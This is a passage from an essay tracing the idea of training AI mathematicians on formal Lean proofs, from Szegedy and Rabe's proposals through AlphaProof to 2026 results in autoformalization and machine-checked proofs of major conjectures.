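The largest test of the idea was Google DeepMind's AlphaProof system. The company announced it in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) and published the method in Nature in November 2025 as *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

The core of AlphaProof's training matches what Szegedy and Rabe had proposed. A version of Gemini, Google's language model, translated about a million human-written problems into Lean. A second network, the prover, searched for proofs. Lean checked them, and the prover trained on the ones that passed. In its press release on the paper, Nature Asia (2025) put the number of translated statements at 80 million, or roughly 80 for each original problem. But AlphaProof learned from separate problems rather than from the books and papers Szegedy and Rabe had in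 mind. Google DeepMind also describes the proofs as training only the prover, so AlphaProof, like the 2022 experiment, left out the step in which a better prover improves the translator.

AlphaProof made better use of wrong translations than Thor had. It tried to disprove each statement as well as prove it, so it could also learn from refuting false ones. Thor would have searched in vain for a proof of the faulty subtraction theorem, which AlphaProof could refute with n = 3 and m = 5. Szegedy had also wanted to refute false candidates, but to discard them rather than learn from them.

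AlphaProof's search came from AlphaZero and worked backwards from the goal, rather than forwards from known theorems as in Szegedy's design. *AlphaProof Paper* (2025), a reader's notes on an account by AlphaProof developer Julian Schrittwieser, describes proving as a game in which each move is a tactic and each position is an unfinished Lean proof. When a tactic splits a goal into several, AlphaProof evaluates the new position by the hardest of them.

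AlphaProof also kept learning while it worked on a contest problem. It made up variations of the problem, tried to prove them, and trained on the proofs until it could solve the original. This is close to the self-play that Szegedy had rejected. He thought nobody could say what such a system should study, but AlphaProof had the contest problem to guide its choice.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem. One of the three was the hardest problem in the contest, which only five contestants solved. A separate DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, with 21 of those points from AlphaProof. Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems needed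 up to three days for some problems.

People translated the contest problems into formal language by hand, even though a DeepMind network had translated a million other problems into Lean. This was probably because a wrong translation in the contest would have meant solving the wrong problem, while in training it is only one odd exercise among millions.

Several problems required an answer as well as a proof. Unlike Codex in 2022, AlphaProof did not receive the answers, so another language model supplied guesses. A reader in Wieser's thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025) quoted the Nature paper's explanation that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the help of Python, generated hundreds of candidate answers, which included the right one each time.

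The published proofs were hard to follow, so Lean experts added comments to them. Eric Wieser of the AlphaProof team answered questions in his thread *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024). There, the Lean user Floris van Doorn described a proof that starts by induction on the number 12. The whole argument is in the first case, and the second is trivial. Lean accepts this, but no person would write it. Starting from human mathematics kept the theorems familiar, as Szegedy had hoped, but it did not make the proofs familiar.

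It is uncertain whether the 2020 and 2021 papers influenced AlphaProof. DeepMind's announcement doesn't mention them, but its long list of acknowledgements includes Wenda Li, a co-author of the 2022 paper, and Henryk Michalewski, who had worked with Szegedy and Rabe on retrieval, so the two groups probably knew of each other's work. But AlphaZero was DeepMind's own system, and any team applying it to mathematics would have needed a large supply of formal problems, whether or not it had read Szegedy.

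## How soon did Rabe expect AI to do mathematics, and did it get there by his route?

Rabe never named a year. In the 2021 paper, he and Szegedy wrote that an artificial mathematician would arrive on "a much shorter time frame than many experts expect". They cited a 2017 survey of AI researchers, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, for the experts' view. By their account, the survey's median answer was that AI would become able to prove publishable theorems autonomously in the 2060s.

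This forecast is hard to get wrong, because even if the first such system had appeared in 2045, it would have been well ahead of the survey. Rabe and Szegedy were more specific about what the system would do without human help: develop theories, make conjectures and write papers.

### Predictions with dates, and an objection

Szegedy later gave a date, though with Wu rather than Rabe. The two had recently co-founded xAI with Elon Musk and others. They told the journalist Christoph Drösser that within two to three years mathematics would be "solved" in the way chess is, meaning that machines would be better than any human at finding proofs. Drösser put this to the mathematician Terence Tao in a 2024 interview, published in English by Scientific American as *AI Will Become Mathematicians' 'Co-Pilot'*. That puts the deadline at roughly 2026 or 2027.

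Tao called the time frame "maybe a little bit aggressive". He expected AI to be a good co-pilot in three years, able to fill in a step that a mathematician believes but can't quite prove. Anything more would probably take another major breakthrough.

Buzzard's objection, made in duck_master's thread in March 2021, was narrower. He doubted that a machine could soon read research in number theory, because experts leave out a great deal and don't indicate whether the reader should fill a gap with a trivial calculation or with a standard theorem whose proof is very hard. Even doctoral students struggle with this. He suspected that people who thought the goal was close were reading a completely different kind of paper. Rute was more hopeful about autoformalization in general, but he didn't expect machines to translate new research papers soon either.

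### What AI had proved by November 2026

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given a fixed number of points in the plane. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this was the first time a language model had settled a fairly famous problem.

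In July Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. The conjecture says that if a map built from polynomials has a quantity called the Jacobian determinant with the same non-zero value everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. The determinant of the new map is −2 everywhere, but the map takes three different points to the same place, so no map can undo it (Fortune, 2026).

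In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, by showing that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time. In October it released 722 mathematics papers at once, by the count in Buzzard's post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog, Xena. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function is zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

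Hardly anyone expected this so soon. Williams reports that experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance of anyone solving another Millennium problem by the end of the year, and that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Rabe and Szegedy were right about the timing if these systems are the kind they described.

The October release comes closest to "papers without human help", but three of the papers were retracted because of a sign error, and *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) calls most of the write-ups impenetrable. The Riemann proof was joint work. According to Alpöge's account, as summarized by MoveTheNeedle.news in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial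 suggestion late in the argument.

There is less evidence of AI choosing its own questions. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis when asked, but had produced a new result that nobody had requested. Claude offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. The result resembles a mathematician's side discovery, although it extended earlier human work and came out of a problem that people had set.

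The most doubtful part is whether AI can develop new theories. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, several mathematicians predicted that AI would be bad at inventing definitions and frameworks. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and was joining OpenAI's safety team, disagreed. He pointed out that people had said the same about contest problems and then about research. The Riemann proof has not settled the question. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because solving them should take a new kind of mathematics, but the proof is so long and rough that, according to Williams, nobody can yet tell whether it contains any.

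Szegedy and Wu's prediction, which included a date, has also proved fairly accurate. For questions that people have already posed, AI now finds proofs that generations of mathematicians missed, which goes far beyond the co-pilot Tao described. "Better than any human" may still be a little strong, since Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, has a rival 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians are still going through.

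### Can a machine read research mathematics?

Buzzard had said he would love to be proved wrong. He later won a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. In September 2025 Rute asked him how he would feel if a company formalized it first. He replied, "I would be elated!" in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* (Poiroux, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat. Rute did not think the methods of the time would be able to do this.

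A year later Anthropic announced that an internal model had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Buzzard compiled the code, more than 13.4 million lines, and confirmed on Xena, in *FLT* (2026), that it checks out. The model had worked through thousands of pages of literature, following a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's proof. The model's proof covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards, but people had already formalized the theorem for the smaller ones.

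This answers most of the 2021 objection, because the literature behind Wiles's proof has plenty of the gaps Buzzard described. But the proof is not quite the modern paper he had in mind, since experts have had three decades to go over and explain it.

Other mathematicians have since formalized recent research. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) lists several results that he and his collaborators formalized within two or three weeks. Formalizing one of them, his 145-page paper with Vlad Vicol, took about 36 hours and produced 270,000 lines. In April he had not expected to be formalizing his own papers by the end of the year. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, provides a basic set of prompts for formalizing any paper under 150 pages that needs nothing beyond Mathlib.

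Armstrong works in analysis, so Buzzard could still have been right that number theory is different. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) suggests that it isn't. The benchmark has 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources. In each, an AI agent has to translate an informal proof and build whatever definitions and lemmas are missing from the library. Success depended less on the field of mathematics than on how well the model could build those missing parts. Szegedy's 2020 design had left open the problem of building them.

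Buzzard has changed his mind about the pace. In his introduction to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), a guest post on his blog, he wrote that he probably wouldn't have believed the post if someone had shown it to him in 2024 as a picture of life in 2026.

### Did AI learn mathematics from formal proofs?

Results at the International Mathematical Olympiad were an early sign that Rabe and Szegedy's route was not the only one. In 2024 AlphaProof worked in Lean, on problems that people had translated for it. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Live Science reported that it solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. In 2026 several AI systems got full marks. Many advances in research mathematics have likewise come from systems built on general-purpose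 language models, according to Nature.

The main argument for training on formal proofs is still Rabe and Szegedy's, that a network can practise on millions of problems without anyone marking its work. AlphaProof learned this way. Rute pointed out in *Is Autoformalization needed?* (Myers, 2024), another discussion on the Lean chat, that DeepSeek-Prover did too. He compared autoformalization to a cannon firing scattershot. Much of it misses, but he thought slightly wrong translations were still valuable as long as nobody expected a clean library from them.

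A prover practising against a checker such as Lean also produces many failed attempts, which the literature lacks. In the 2024 interview, Tao said that the most valuable training examples would be attempts that nearly worked, together with the repairs that saved them, but mathematicians publish only the successful version. Translating every paper would therefore not recover the failures.

On the other hand, a checker gives fairly limited feedback. Lean can point to the line where a proof breaks, but it accepts a pointless step as readily as the key idea, whereas a teacher would explain which idea mattered and why. Far more mathematics is also written in ordinary language than in Lean, and general models have improved so quickly that a specialized formal system may be out of date before its builders finish it.

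The order of events favours the second view. Language models reached gold-medal level with proofs in ordinary language in the summer of 2025, when formalizing a serious theorem still took a lot of human help. Armstrong says formalization went from "possible" to "easy" in the six months before October 2026. Rabe and Szegedy had expected translation to make a machine good at mathematics, but it looks more as if models became good at mathematics first and could then translate it.

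This is not conclusive. Thor and AlphaProof both learned from unreliable translations, so a company could have trained on machine-translated problems long before translation became easy. A model that answers in English may have learned partly from Lean, and only the companies know how much English and how much Lean they trained on.

### Translating mathematics at scale

Whatever its role in training, translation on the scale Rabe and Szegedy imagined has begun. In an early example, Gauss, a system from the company Math Inc., finished a Lean proof of the strong prime number theorem in September 2025. The theorem estimates how many primes lie below a given number and puts a tight limit on the error. The proof took Gauss about three weeks, while a human project on the prime number theorem had taken about 18 months.

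The comparison makes Gauss look better than it should. Rute noted that many people on the human project were learning Lean as they went, and Gauss adapted some of that project's files. People also wrote a "blueprint" for Gauss that broke the proof into small lemmas, according to Poiroux, who answered questions for Math Inc. When Gauss got stuck, they added intermediate steps or corrected a mistranslation. The company did not disclose the cost.

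Mistranslations cause more trouble in a long project than in a set of separate exercises, because later proofs may rely on them. In a toy example from Rute, a system asked to state that a half is less than one might write `1/2 < 1`. By default, Lean treats these as natural numbers and rounds 1/2 down to 0, so the lemma states that 0 is less than 1, which is true but doesn't help in a proof about one half. Poiroux said that such mistakes had happened a few times, and that Gauss sometimes skipped the bad lemma and sometimes used it.

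Eight months later, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) at Meta came much closer to the original plan of reading books. In *AutoformBot*, they used thousands of AI agents to formalize mathematics from 26 open-access textbooks in fields from algebra to probability. The resulting library, Atlas, has over 45,000 definitions, theorems and other declarations in 500,000 lines of Lean. It is similar in size to the biggest libraries of 2019, which people had built over many years. Rabe and Szegedy wanted such a library as training material, whereas Rammal and colleagues emphasize its use in verifying new mathematics, whether written by a person or a machine.

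Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*, thinks the time has come to formalize all known mathematics. Avigad, Buzzard and their five co-authors like the goal but worry about rushing it. Their example is a project to formalize Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in higher dimensions. Math Inc produced its own version in February 2026. When the original team tried to clean up Math Inc's code for the 8-dimensional case, they found it easier to throw it away and start again, still with plenty of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues expect the 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem to have little lasting value either, because hardly anyone doubted the theorem and other mathematicians can't build on the code.

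One difficulty is that a good library takes more than translation, as Oliver Nash, one of the seven, had pointed out in the 2024 discussion. An author proves a theorem in whatever form suits the paper, but a library needs a form that other people can use for different purposes. Working out that form is mathematics, and Nash said it was the main thing that slowed his work on Mathlib. This matters little for a training loop, because an ugly proof is still a valid example. Rabe and Szegedy might therefore have been able to use code that is useless to mathematicians.

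### Formal language as a check

Training is only one use of formal language. In 2026 AI companies also used Lean to convince people that a finished proof was correct, and for this purpose it hardly matters how the model learned mathematics.

The Riemann hypothesis is the clearest case, because Alpöge released no ordinary paper, only 17 million lines of Lean. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, counted 175,187 files, about 21 times as many as Mathlib has. No one could have refereed the proof by reading it. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in a joint statement on the Lean community blog, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

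The communities also had to confirm that the code proves the right statement. This was fairly easy, because Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis and experts had vetted its wording. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly.

Most new results don't already have a vetted statement. OpenAI's October release included 290 results with Lean code, and Buzzard found that for around 38 of them the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

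A longer statement is harder to check. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Understanding the statement alone requires reading about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He wrote that the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. In 2020, Szegedy had proposed using the same reasoning to filter translations.

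Avigad and colleagues would like AI to use Lean earlier, writing formal proofs as it works and dropping any line of reasoning that fails Lean's check. This is close to what Rabe and Szegedy meant by grounding, and it would work with a model that learned all its mathematics from English.

### Proofs that nobody can read

Rabe and Szegedy also worried in 2021 that machines might produce results people can't understand. Every number theorist knows the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but the proof is hard to understand. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge tried to make it readable and gave up after more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

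Tao had warned of this at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, saying that mathematics was very close to having a major result with a verified proof that no human could understand or explain. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, said this could lead to a vastly larger literature with no community of experts who understand it, like old papers that nobody reads any more.

The mathematician Daniel Litt is more optimistic. He imagined a library containing a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides to explain them, and thought mathematicians would be thrilled and get straight to work. He pictured them first asking how to prove the Riemann hypothesis. They now have a proof of it, but nobody who can explain it to them.
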